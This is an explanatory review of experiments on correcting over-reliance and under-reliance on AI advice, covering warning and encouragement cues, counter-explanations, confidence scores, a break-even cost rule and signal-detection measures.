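The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues cite other research in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources or made claims their sources didn't support. Some participants saw the presence of links alone as a sign of credibility, so bad links could encourage people to accept wrong answers without checking them.

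Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on the answers with contradictory explanations than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so anyone who rejected an answer because of one was rejecting a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues generated the explanations with a model from 2024, and newer models may contradict themselves less often.

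## Experiments that correct both errors

Most experiments on reliance test either a warning or encouragement, and their tasks differ. Their results therefore can't show whether reliance is easier to lower than to raise, which was the first of the three claims about the asymmetry. A fair test needs both corrections in one experiment, with cues that differ only in direction.

The measured effect of a correction also depends on how often the user accepts advice to begin with. Suppose a user accepts 90% of it. In the signal detection model, a push of half a standard deviation towards caution lowers acceptance to 78%, while an equally strong push towards acceptance raises it to only 96%. Measured in percentage points, reliance appears to fall twice as easily as it rises. For a user who starts at 50%, both pushes move acceptance by 19 points.

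People also need an equally good reason to change in each direction, so the better choice should be better by the same margin.

### One message for both errors

In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) extended their drone experiment to cover under-trust. Seventy people inspected 24 checkpoints for potholes in three blocks of eight. Half had good weather, then a storm, then good weather, and the other half had a storm, then good weather, then a storm. Everyone could see a meter showing the drone's reliability, which dropped sharply in storms.

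Some people in each half also got a cue when their recent choices suggested over-trust or under-trust. In both cases, the cue was the sentence that had worked best in the one-way experiment: "This choice might not be a good idea." It appeared after people chose the drone in a storm or chose to inspect by hand in good weather. The cue meant to raise trust was therefore a warning against the user's own choice and did not praise the drone.

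The last column of the table shows how much smaller the share of wrong choices was with the cue. In the storm that followed good weather, for example, people wrongly chose the drone 72% of the time without the cue and 50% with it, a relative reduction of 31%.

| Block | Better choice | Manual, without cue | Manual, with cue | Reduction in wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good weather (1st of 3) | Drone | 23% | 19% | 17% |
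| Storm (2nd) | By hand | 28% | 50% | 31% |
| Good weather (3rd) | Drone | 26% | 22% | 15% |
| Storm (1st of 3) | By hand | 46% | 45% | None |
| Good weather (2nd) | Drone | 32% | 22% | 31% |
| Storm (3rd) | By hand | 63% | 71% | 22% |

After the first change in the weather, the cue made a difference of 22 points in the storm, when people should have inspected by hand, and 10 points in good weather, when they should have used the drone. In the last blocks, the differences were 8 and 4 points. There was much less under-trust to correct, so these differences alone are not clear support for claim 1. After the first change, the cue reduced wrong choices by the same proportion in both directions. The downward correction was still stronger when measured in odds, with the cue multiplying the odds of the better choice by 2.6 in the storm and by 1.7 in good weather.

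The experiment was too small to show whether the two effects (22 points and 10) differ on any scale. The four groups had 14 to 21 people, so each effect has a margin of error of about 20 points, and the gap between them has a margin of about 31. Okamura and Yamada didn't test that gap. They analysed each group separately and found that people with the cue changed their behaviour significantly after the first change in the weather, in both directions, while people without it didn't. A significant change in one group and not in another doesn't establish that the two groups differ.

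The two corrections also differed in how often the cue appeared and how much it could help. It appeared at 31% of checkpoints in storms but only 15% in good weather, because people made more mistakes in storms. There was also more reason to follow it in storms, when people were 29 percentage points more accurate than the drone, than in good weather, when they were only five points less accurate. Using the drone 10 points more often in good weather should raise accuracy by only half a point, while inspecting by hand 22 points more often in a storm should raise it by about six.

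The instructions also favoured the drone. According to Okamura, people who started in good weather read that the drone was almost perfect, and everyone read that manual inspection was right about 75% of the time, which was below the true figure. Okamura thinks the instructions are one reason over-trust was easier to see than under-trust.

Under-trust didn't seem to respond more slowly than over-trust. In the good weather that followed a storm, the share of checkpoints where the cue appeared fell by about 70%, from 24% of the third to fifth checkpoints to 7% of the last three. In the storm that followed good weather, it fell by 60%, from 48% to 19%.

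The cue's effect on performance is less certain than its effect on choices. In the original paper, the combined sensitivity (*d′*) of person and drone in that storm is 1.29 with the cue and 1.02 without it. In Okamura's later dissertation, the figures for the same groups are 1.25 and 1.12, which is about half the advantage.

### When people take over too often

Okamura ran another experiment on both over-trust and under-trust, using a task that produced more under-trust. Thirty-two people guided a drone along a 10-kilometre course. The drone could fly itself, but people could take over at any moment with the arrow keys. In good weather, the autopilot succeeded 91% to 93% of the time, and people flying by hand succeeded about 80% of the time. In a storm, the autopilot's success rate fell to 69%. Seventeen people had only a reliability meter. The other 15 had the meter and also got a message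 when their choice of automatic or manual control seemed inappropriate.

| Part of the course | Better pilot | Flown by hand, without cue | Flown by hand, with cue | Reduction in wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good weather | Drone | 67% | 51% | 24% |
| Storm | Person | 69% | 74% | 16% |
| Good weather | Drone | 57% | 48% | 16% |

Here the upward corrections, at 16 and 9 points, were larger than the downward correction of 5 points. These differences have margins of error of 17 to 22 points, so they don't show that under-trust is easier to correct. But they reverse the pattern of the pothole experiment. In both experiments, the cue had its largest effect, in percentage points, where people were making the most mistakes.

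People may have distrusted this drone because they could watch it drift. Forty percent said they had taken over when they thought it was about to leave the course. The cue appeared most often in good weather, when these interventions usually did more harm than good. People without the cue strayed an average of 3.5 metres from the middle of the course, worse than the autopilot alone (2.7 metres). People with the cue strayed an average of 2.4 metres, though the difference between the two groups just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

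### Arguments for and against the advice

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason gave people arguments, whereas the messages in the drone experiments gave no reasons. Laypeople answered 30 science questions, each with two options, and doctors diagnosed 30 fictional patients, each with four possible conditions. For each question or patient, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, answered again, learned which answer was correct and rated their trust.

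Srinivasan and Thomason first checked that doctors relied on the AI more when they trusted it more. When doctors disagreed with the AI, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Because the researchers pooled all the doctors' decisions, some of these differences may reflect some doctors being more trusting than others, rather than changes in each doctor's trust.

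The upward cue, shown when trust was below 5, was a three- or four-sentence explanation supporting the AI's answer, and people had to wait 15 seconds before making their final choice. The downward cue, shown when trust was above 8, was a counter-explanation in which the AI kept its answer but gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested each cue with groups of 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. The table shows the range of effects at moments of low or high trust in three settings: laypeople with a well-calibrated AI, laypeople with an overconfident AI, and doctors with a well-calibrated AI.

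| Cue | Error it targets | Fall in that error | Fall in both error rates combined | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation at low trust | Under-reliance | 13–31% | 9–38% | 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation at high trust | Over-reliance | 10–23% | 19–36% | 8–20% |

Most of the improvements from explanations and all of those from counter-explanations were statistically significant. The ranges overlap, and correcting under-trust worked at least as well as correcting over-trust.

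Both cues also seem to have helped people tell right advice from wrong. In at least one setting for each cue, the combined error rate fell by more than the targeted error did, so the other error must have fallen too.

The content of the arguments may explain this. GPT-4o wrote a case for and against every option, and some of the cases were visibly weak. One question asked which property of water makes it good at dissolving salts. The correct answer was strong polarity, and GPT-4o's case against it was that low pH might help with certain salts. A reader who found that unconvincing had a reason to keep the correct answer.

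Showing the arguments all the time worked less well. Constant explanations made the doctors less accurate and led laypeople with low trust in the well-calibrated AI to reject more of its correct advice. Constant counter-explanations helped less than triggered ones, and people with high trust in the overconfident AI did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant explanations exposed people to so many misleading arguments that they stopped believing them, and that people may read counter-explanations less closely when they always appear.

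Comparing groups only at moments of low trust can be misleading, because the cues themselves affect trust. Someone whose trust is still below 5 after reading 20 explanations may be harder to persuade than a typical low-trust person who has read none. Comparing all decisions avoids this problem, but it showed smaller benefits from triggered counter-explanations. The low- and high-trust results also depend on few people. In most groups, fewer than 10 participants had at least three relevant decisions from which to calculate a personal error rate.

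The 15-second wait that came with the explanations may also have caused some of the improvement. A group that waited without seeing an explanation would have separated the two effects.

In a further experiment, each participant could get either cue, depending on their trust at the time. These participants had the highest accuracy and the lowest combined error rate of any group, among both laypeople and doctors, so using one cue did not seem to undermine the other.

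### A test with a language model

Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the science task with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in place of the simulated AI. Thirty people received each cue when their level of trust called for it, and another 30 received neither.

| Measure | Without cues | With cues |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
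| Accuracy at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Under-reliance fell by 21 percentage points and over-reliance by 14. The drop in under-reliance was also larger as a share of the errors (32% compared with 25%) and in odds. *Adjust for Trust* reports no significance tests for these results, and each group was small, so the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

The downward cue, a counter-explanation, appeared only when the model's own answers varied, which is a sign that its advice may be wrong. The model answered each question ten times and gave its most common answer as its advice. The software took the counter-explanation from an attempt that had reached the other answer, so it had none to show if all ten attempts agreed. The confidence score contained similar information, but an argument for the other answer is harder to overlook.

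### Two unequal delays

One of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments seems to support claim 1. When trust was low, people saw a message that the AI was thinking and waited 10 seconds for its answer. When trust was high, they saw the answer immediately but had to wait 10 seconds before making their final choice. The forced pause reduced over-reliance, but the "thinking" message did not reduce under-reliance or make people more accurate.

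The two cues lasted equally long but differed in what people could do while they waited. During the forced pause, the software asked people to consider the AI's answer carefully, and they could compare it with their own. During the "thinking" message, they had no answer to consider and could only infer that the AI was working harder, though it did no extra reasoning.

A matched test would ask people with low trust to spend 10 seconds considering an answer they could already see. That might reduce under-reliance if they had been dismissing right answers without reading them. It might also give them time to think of more reasons to reject the advice. Either result would be better evidence of how raising trust differs from lowering it than the comparison between a pause and a progress message.

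### Scores that can point either way

A single cue can also push reliance up in some cases and down in others. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge whether 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. Most participants also saw predictions from an AI that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. One group saw only the predictions. Three others saw the predictions with one of the following:

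- a statement, before they started, that the AI was right 80% of the time
- the AI's confidence in each prediction
- the AI's accuracy for similar people, shown next to its overall accuracy of 80%

Behzad and colleagues produced the last of these by training a second, simpler model on the AI's mistakes. This model grouped people by characteristics such as age and working hours, and each group's score was the share of its members whose income the AI had predicted correctly. The second model was only 66% accurate at recognising the AI's mistakes.

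Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that both kinds of score were low for half of the AI's wrong predictions and misleadingly high for the other half. The table shows how each kind of information changed the odds of agreeing with the AI, compared with seeing the prediction alone. A value of 2 means the odds doubled, for example from 3 to 1 (75% agreement) to 6 to 1 (86%). A dagger marks a statistically significant change.

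| Information | AI right | AI wrong, low score | AI wrong, high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy only | 1.32† | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Confidence | 2.06† | 0.61† | 2.79† |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.23† | 0.55† | 1.88† |

The statement about overall accuracy raised agreement by a similar amount whether the AI was right or wrong, but only the increase for correct predictions was significant. People in that group saw no scores but judged the same cases. The other two kinds of information made people less likely to accept wrong predictions when the scores were low and more likely to accept them when the scores were high.

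High scores raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as low scores reduced it. High scores multiplied the odds of acceptance by 2.79 and 1.88, while low scores divided them by 1.65 and 1.81. The high and low scores came from different cases, only a handful of each, and some scores may have been further from 80% than others. Agreement also includes cases where people would have given the same answer anyway. Still, these figures show no sign that people resist trusting the AI more.

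Accuracy improved modestly. People who saw confidence scores were right 82.5% of the time and those who saw the AI's accuracy for similar people 81.5%, compared with 79.0% for people who saw only predictions and 78.0% for a control group without AI. Half of the scores attached to wrong predictions were misleading by design, so the scores' harms partly offset their benefits. Behzad and colleagues think showing accuracy for similar people calibrated trust slightly better than showing confidence, but the difference between those two groups was not significant.

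### Introductions that raise or lower trust

Introductions could offer a simpler comparison, since a designer can write two versions of the same text. In one experiment, forty people took a 17-minute motorway drive in an automated car after an introduction intended to either raise or lower their trust in the car. Those given the trust-raising introduction reported more trust and watched the road less. When they had to take over to avoid a collision, they did so more than a second later on average than the other group, and six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group.

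The introductions clearly affected behaviour, but the experiment compared them only with each other. The difference could have come from the trust-raising introduction, the trust-lowering one, or both. A two-way experiment needs a group given a neutral introduction to measure whether one effect is larger than the other.

The chatbot study by Ding and colleagues can't measure one either, because an observer chose when to intervene. Participants' trust was also slow to change without a cue, staying the same on 16 of the 25 occasions when the chatbot's answers got worse.

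### Direction or content

These experiments give little support to Claim 1 as a general rule. In the first pothole comparison, downward cues did better in percentage points and odds, but not as a share of wrong choices. Results from the piloting experiment, the language-model test and the income scores all point in the opposite direction, though none shows a reliable difference between upward and downward corrections.

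The information a cue gives seems to matter more than its direction. Arguments about a particular answer, scores for a particular prediction, and messages about a choice people had just made could all raise or lower trust. A general statement of accuracy raised acceptance of both right and wrong predictions, and a message that the AI was thinking had no measurable effect. An experiment that uses a specific warning to lower trust and vague encouragement to raise it will therefore make under-trust look hard to correct, even if direction makes no difference.

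This fits the argument of Ventura and colleagues that a cue should help people recognise when a system is reliable, rather than change their average level of trust. It also helps explain why more detail didn't improve people's judgement when they priced used cars in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues. Across all versions of the interface, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, and the AI's advice was correct in about two-thirds of those. The income scores had a more useful effect because they were lower in some of the cases where the AI was wrong.

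Agreement between two AIs can also encourage people to trust a particular answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, quiz teams switched answers 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, compared with 68% on average. Agreement is less reliable evidence when the AIs tend to make the same mistakes.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) proposes choosing whether to raise or lower trust in the AI separately for each decision. Its software predicts what the person would decide alone, combines that with the AI's recommendation to get a target decision, and uses a language model's analysis to steer the person towards it. This analysis can therefore support or oppose the AI's recommendation. The method depends on the target being more accurate than either the person or the AI, which is unlikely if they tend to make the same mistakes, so the paper recommends collecting pilot data first.

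Claim 1 might still hold for people who avoid AI altogether, because they never open the program where the encouragement would appear. Participants in the argument and income experiments saw the AI's advice in every case, whether they trusted it or not.

A decisive experiment would give people general or specific cues to rely on AI more or less. Participants would start from about 50% reliance and have the same amount to gain from changing their minds in either direction. The experiment would also need neutral groups and many more participants. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the upward and downward effects would require about 330 people in each of four groups, assuming that people varied as much as they did in the pothole experiment. Those four groups would test only one kind of cue, with and without the cue in each direction.

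## Choosing the size of the correction

A designer who knows whether to raise or lower trust, and has a cue that does it, still has to decide how large the correction should be. A warning helped Ann, who accepted right and wrong advice at the same rate, only if accepting a wrong answer harmed her more than twice as much as rejecting a right one. A similar threshold exists for any user and any cue.

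### The break-even rule

As before, only disagreements count. Let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. A warning prevents some over-reliance in the other 1 − *p* and causes some under-reliance in the *p*, so it pays only if:

(1 − *p*) × fall in wrong advice accepted × cost of over-reliance > *p* × fall in right advice accepted × cost of under-reliance

Encouragement raises both acceptance rates, so the rule is reversed. It pays only if:

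*p* × rise in right advice accepted × cost of under-reliance > (1 − *p*) × rise in wrong advice accepted × cost of over-reliance

For a yes-or-no task, a designer with no record of users' first answers can apply the same arithmetic to all cases, using the AI's overall accuracy in place of *p*. Mishra and colleagues did this for their used-car experiment. Their AI was right 75% of the time, so accepting one percentage point more of the right advice offset rejecting three points less of the wrong advice. Between the simplest and most detailed interfaces, participants rejected only 0.88 points less of the wrong advice for each extra point of the right advice they accepted. A general increase in agreement with the AI would have produced a similar ratio, 1.00.

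Both rules assume that a user who rejects wrong advice ends up right. This holds for yes-or-no questions if the user keeps their first answer. When there are more than two possible answers, the user can reject wrong advice and still be wrong. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, had people either type out distorted characters themselves or leave them to an AI. Those who typed them were right 84.4% of the time. If users who reject wrong advice are right only that often, 100 rejections prevent about 84 errors, which reduces the benefit of a warning.

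The harm from over-reliance depends partly on how well the user would do without the AI. In the simulations of *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), over-reliance was most common when a poor AI helped with hard tasks (a rate of 0.28). The errors did only moderate harm, because the simulated users would also have done badly alone.

### Better judgement, more errors

Suppose a user disagrees with an AI 1,000 times and the AI is right 800 times. A warning reduces the user's acceptance of correct advice from 70% to 60%, and of wrong advice from 50% to 30%.

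| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected (out of 800) | 240 | 320 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 200) | 100 | 60 |
| Total errors | 340 | 380 |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 0.52 | 0.78 |

The warning prevents 40 cases of over-reliance and causes 80 of under-reliance, so it does as much good as harm if a case of over-reliance is twice as harmful as a case of under-reliance.

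The user nevertheless became better at telling right advice from wrong. Imagine scoring every piece of advice by how convincing the user finds it. The scores for right advice form one bell curve, and those for wrong advice form another, usually centred lower. *d′* is the distance between the centres of two such curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains for signals and noise. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the standard formula to people checking AI-assisted work:

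*d′* = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0. Without the warning, *d′* is 0.524 − 0, or about 0.52. With it, *d′* is 0.253 − (−0.524), or about 0.78.

Errors rose because the user also became more cautious. If *d′* had risen to 0.78 while the user still accepted 70% of the right advice, they would have accepted 40% of the wrong advice and made 320 errors, 20 fewer than before the warning.

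Accepting everything would have produced only 200 errors. When the AI is right in four out of five disagreements and the two kinds of error are equally bad, the user needs strong grounds to reject its advice. Peh and colleagues' formula for the best threshold implies that the user should reject advice only if it looks at least four times as typical of wrong advice as of right advice. A user with a *d′* of 0.78 rarely sees advice like that. With the best threshold, they would accept about 98.5% of the right advice and 92% of the wrong advice, and make 196 errors, only four fewer than if they accepted everything.

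The ranking changes when over-reliance costs more. This table counts each case of under-reliance as one unit of cost:

| Cost of each case of over-reliance | Accept everything | No warning | Warning | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 340 | 380 | 800 |
| 2 | 400 | 440 | 440 | 800 |
| 3 | 600 | 540 | 500 | 800 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1,240 | 920 | 800 |

At a cost of 2, the warning does as well as no warning, but accepting everything is still better than either. The warning becomes the best option at about 2.3. Above 8, the user would do better to ignore the AI whenever it disagrees with them. A designer should therefore compare a warning with both extremes as well as with the existing interface.

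### Why half-wrong advice flatters warnings

The same warning can look good or bad depending on how often the AI is right. Here are the results for 1,000 disagreements if the acceptance rates stay the same and only *p* changes:

| AI right in disagreements (*p*) | Errors without warning | Errors with warning | Errors if user accepts everything | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 350 | 500 | 0.5 |
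| 80% | 340 | 380 | 200 | 2 |
| 95% | 310 | 395 | 50 | 9.5 |

The last column shows how harmful an over-reliance mistake must be, relative to an under-reliance mistake, for the warning to do as much good as harm. At 50%, the warning reduces errors and would be worthwhile even if over-reliance were somewhat less harmful than under-reliance. At 95%, over-reliance would have to be 9.5 times as harmful.

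Experiments often use far more wrong advice than a working product would give. Half of the logic advice in Bo and colleagues' experiment was wrong. Such a high error rate favours warnings even more than the first row suggests, because *p* also depends on the user. If an AI is right half the time on yes-or-no questions and a user is right 70% of the time, the user will be right in 70% of their disagreements, provided the two make errors independently, so *p* is only 30%.

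Two datasets in *Beyond AI advice* show how much *p* depends on the user's own accuracy. People judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. People judging whether book reviews were positive were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI. If the users' errors were unrelated to the AI's, *p* would be about 87% for the hotel reviews and 42% for the book reviews, although the two AIs were almost equally accurate. The warning in the example would add errors in the hotel task and prevent them in the book task.

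*Beyond AI advice* reports that the AI was right 77% of the time across its ten datasets. The AI disagreed with people and was right in 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%, so *p*, the share of disagreements in which it was right, is about 62%. In these disagreements, people accepted 34% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice. At those rates, they would make about 485 errors in 1,000 disagreements, compared with 380 if they accepted all the advice.

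Encouragement could help here even if it didn't improve people's judgement. If it raised acceptance of right advice to 50%, it would raise acceptance of wrong advice to about 33% at the same *d′*. That would prevent 99 cases of under-reliance and add 49 of over-reliance, so it would be worthwhile unless a case of over-reliance did more than about twice as much harm as a case of under-reliance.

A designer can apply an experiment's results to a product by putting the measured acceptance rates into the rule with the product's own *p*. The answer is still a guess, because people may respond differently to a warning when errors are rare.

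### Which error does more harm

Claim 3, that the two errors do unequal harm, determines how heavily the rule weighs each error. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) argue in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* that in health care, over-reliance is worse than under-reliance. They showed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, mock-ups of chatbot answers, half of which were wrong, and asked whether the workers would follow the advice.

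They argue that a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on the existing standard of care, meaning her training, supervisors and peers. The chatbot has failed to help, but the patient is no worse off than before it existed. A worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose, and the patient is then worse off because of the chatbot.

Doubting correct AI advice does little harm when the worker has a good alternative to fall back on. If she phones a supervisor who confirms the answer, she loses a few minutes. But if the advice contradicts her own mistaken judgement and she has nobody to ask, rejecting it means she acts on her mistake.

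Wadhwa and colleagues describe the usual standard of care as often poor or slow. The workers have limited training, little supervision and delayed access to experts. One said that her supervisor is often a few kilometres away and that she rarely has a phone signal at her childcare centre. A missed referral for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, can be fatal whether or not a chatbot had recommended the referral. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) likewise notes that doctors could cause preventable deaths by rejecting an accurate AI diagnosis.

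Part of the disagreement is about the baseline. Over-reliance does harm compared with either having no AI or the best care available, while under-reliance does harm only compared with the best care and is otherwise a missed opportunity. A hospital that has promised not to make anyone worse off might reasonably use no AI as its baseline, while one trying to save as many patients as possible would use the best care available. Wadhwa and colleagues recorded which advice workers said they would follow, not what happened to patients, so their results can't show how much harm either error does.

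The two errors can also have the same consequence. One answer in the study wrongly said that a child who had missed the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not have it later. A worker who followed that advice would leave the child unvaccinated, as would one who held the same false belief and rejected a chatbot's correct advice to vaccinate.

The harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting an AI's advice depends on what the AI recommends. Suppose missing a disease is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. If the AI finds disease and the doctor doesn't, wrongly accepting the advice causes a false alarm, and wrongly rejecting it means missing the disease. The doctor should accept the advice if it has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right. If the AI finds nothing and the doctor suspects disease, the harms are reversed, and the doctor should accept the advice only if it has more than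 a 10 in 11 chance of being right. Using the same warning in both cases would make it too strong when the AI finds disease or too weak when it finds nothing.

*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) tested AI advisers in a setting where missing a disease was worse than raising a false alarm. One adviser almost exclusively encouraged the expert to change negative diagnoses to positive ones. The expert made more errors overall because the adviser was designed to avoid missing disease, even if that meant more false alarms. The adviser would have scored worse if it had been evaluated only on the number of errors, even though it did what its designers intended.

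Sometimes a cue reduces over-reliance without reducing good reliance, so a designer doesn't have to weigh the two errors against each other. Wadhwa and colleagues gave workers the same advice in different voices. With a neutral voice, workers accepted 82% to 86% of the right answers and 53% to 56% of the wrong ones, depending on how contested the question was. With the formal voice of the health department, they accepted 89% to 91% of the right answers and 7% to 9% of the wrong ones. But each percentage comes from only about 10 to 20 answers, so the effect needs a larger test.

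### Adjusting in small steps

These pieces can be combined into a procedure for choosing the strength of a warning:

1. Set the costs by asking how many right answers users could reject for the sake of avoiding one wrong answer.
2. Pilot the weakest version of the cue.
3. Measure acceptance of right and wrong advice, with and without the cue.
4. If the cue pays, try a slightly stronger version and compare it with the last one.
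5. Stop when the next step would cost more than it saves.

For the first step, the designer should set separate costs for different kinds of advice, as in the diagnosis example, and include the user's time. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a user who weighs accuracy against effort. If a right decision is worth £10 more than a wrong one and working it out takes effort worth £1, it makes sense for the user to accept advice from an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are. A warning that makes this user do the work may improve their decisions but still leave them worse off.

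Starting with a weak cue matters because each extra dose of caution tends to do more harm than the last. In the signal detection example of overshoot, the user initially accepted 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. The table below applies the rule to each dose, assuming 1,000 disagreements, a *p* of 80% and over-reliance that is 3.5 times as harmful as under-reliance.

| Doses of warning | Right advice lost by this dose | Wrong advice avoided by this dose | Break-even cost ratio for this dose | Total cost of errors |
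|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 500 |
| One | 96 | 40 | 2.4 | 456 |
| Two | 136 | 34 | 4.0 | 473 |
| Three | 160 | 24 | 6.7 | 549 |

One dose of the warning is better than two, but two are better than none, so a designer who tested only the stronger, two-dose warning might adopt it. The second dose would be worth adding only if over-reliance were more than four times as harmful as under-reliance.

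Measuring both acceptance rates also shows what to adjust. Schoeffer points out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that two interventions can raise accuracy equally while one increases reliance on the AI and the other reduces it. If *d′* rises but errors rise too, the cue contains useful information, and the designer should try to keep that information while softening the tone. If *d′* stays the same, the cue has only changed how often people accept advice, and better information about individual cases would probably help more than a stronger warning.

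In a small pilot, a user may accept all five pieces of right advice, and this 100% acceptance rate makes *d′* infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, so 5 out of 5 becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

The break-even ratio is also uncertain. Even with 1,000 disagreements in each group, the ratio of 2 in the first worked example could plausibly be from about 1 to 4. A designer who thinks over-reliance is ten times as bad as under-reliance can go ahead with the warning in that example, but one who thinks it is two and a half times as bad needs more data or a better cue.

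A trust questionnaire is quicker than these measurements but can't replace them, because people with the same score can accept very different shares of right and wrong advice. A target range of scores may still help identify a problem. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) propose aiming for moderate to high trust and treating complete trust as a possible sign of over-trust. Their cut-offs come from surveys of people who had watched short videos about facial recognition and biometric payments.

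### Showing a cue only when it helps

The procedure above chooses one strength of cue for everyone. Fukuchi and Yamada's method, Pred-RC (short for Predictive Reliance Calibrator), decides separately for each task whether to show a cue. It makes two predictions: how likely the person is to hand the task to the AI if they see the cue, and how likely if they don't. It then compares both with the AI's estimated chance of success, and shows the cue if that would bring the person's reliance closer to the AI's chance of success by more than a set margin. (The paper's printed formula has the inequality the wrong way round, which contradicts its explanation and examples.)

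For one image of distorted characters, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. Pred-RC predicted that the person would choose the AI with a probability of 65.7% if they saw its confidence score and 34.9% if they didn't. Showing the score would reduce the gap between the AI's chance of success and the person's probability of choosing it from 50.5 points to 19.7, so the software displayed the score, and the person chose the AI.

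Okamura and Yamada's drone software reacted to a count of recent choices that looked wrong. Pred-RC also uses which tasks the person has seen, which cues appeared and where the AI failed. Fukuchi and Yamada trained its prediction model on 151 people who each worked through 60 images and saw confidence scores at random times. The AI could read 90% of the images in one style, 60% in another and none in two others, and the researchers mixed the styles so that it was right half the time. The model predicted people's choices with 81.6% accuracy.

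The researchers then tested Pred-RC on 52 new people and compared them with the original 151. They used F1 to score how well people's choices matched the AI's successes. People chose less well with fewer cues when the cues appeared at random, but showing fewer cues made little difference when Pred-RC chose when to show them. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but Fukuchi and Yamada did not randomly assign people to the two methods, since the comparison group came from the earlier data collection.

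In one session where the method worked, Pred-RC displayed a high confidence score for the first image and nothing for the next three, which were similar, and the person correctly left all four to the AI. It then displayed low scores for two unfamiliar images, and the person typed them by hand. In another session, Fukuchi and Yamada had limited cues to about a fifth of the images, and none appeared until the sixth. The person gave the AI three images in a row that it got wrong, then stopped using it, even for an image it would have got right. Pred-RC had estimated a chance of about 96% that the person would choose the AI for that image, with or without a cue, even though they had just watched the AI fail three times.

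Fukuchi and Yamada suggest using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, to balance better performance against the burden of interrupting people. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes related methods that learn to show AI support only when it is likely to help.

Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that Pred-RC has a more basic limitation because it doesn't account for how good the person is at the task. If an AI has an 80% chance of success and the person has 60%, the person should always use the AI. But Pred-RC aims for 80% reliance, so it would withhold a cue that raised reliance from 80% to 95%.

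A version based on expected benefit would multiply the change in reliance by the difference between the AI's chance of success and the person's. For the image the AI had an 85.4% chance of reading, the cue raised predicted reliance by 30.8 points. If the person had an 84.4% chance of reading it, the average for people who typed images by hand, the cue raised the chance of a right answer by only 0.3 points. If the person's chance were also 84.4% on an image the AI had a 5% chance of reading, a cue that cut reliance from 50% to 20% would raise the chance of a right answer by about 24 points.

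## What lowering trust does to satisfaction and adoption

A cue that reduces over-reliance may also make people like a product less or stop using it. Discussions of this cost often merge four outcomes:

- liking, or how pleasant, easy or satisfying people find the system
- stated trust, or how far they say they trust it
- intention to use, or whether they say they would try it or carry on with it
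- continued use, or whether they are still using it weeks later

Satisfaction and adoption don't always go together. A nurse may dislike a compulsory checklist and still complete it every day, while a tourist may enjoy a translation app but stop using it after the holiday. A fall in stated trust isn't a problem in itself, because the cue was meant to correct over-trust.

Losing users can cancel out a cue's benefits. Suppose an AI helps its users make 10 more correct decisions per 100, and a forced pause raises that to 12. If the pause makes more than one in six users stop using the AI, the AI adds fewer correct decisions in total than it did before. This assumes that the people who leave benefited as much from the AI as those who stay. If they had mostly been accepting bad advice, losing them may not reduce the total.

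### Making people think

The best-known evidence that lowering trust has a drawback comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In the study, 199 people saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. Three others were meant to make people think first by requiring them to give an initial answer, wait 30 seconds or click.

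When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the immediate designs and 48% with the others. They also rated their agreement with four statements from 1 to 5:

| Statement | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would like to use this system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| I trust this AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
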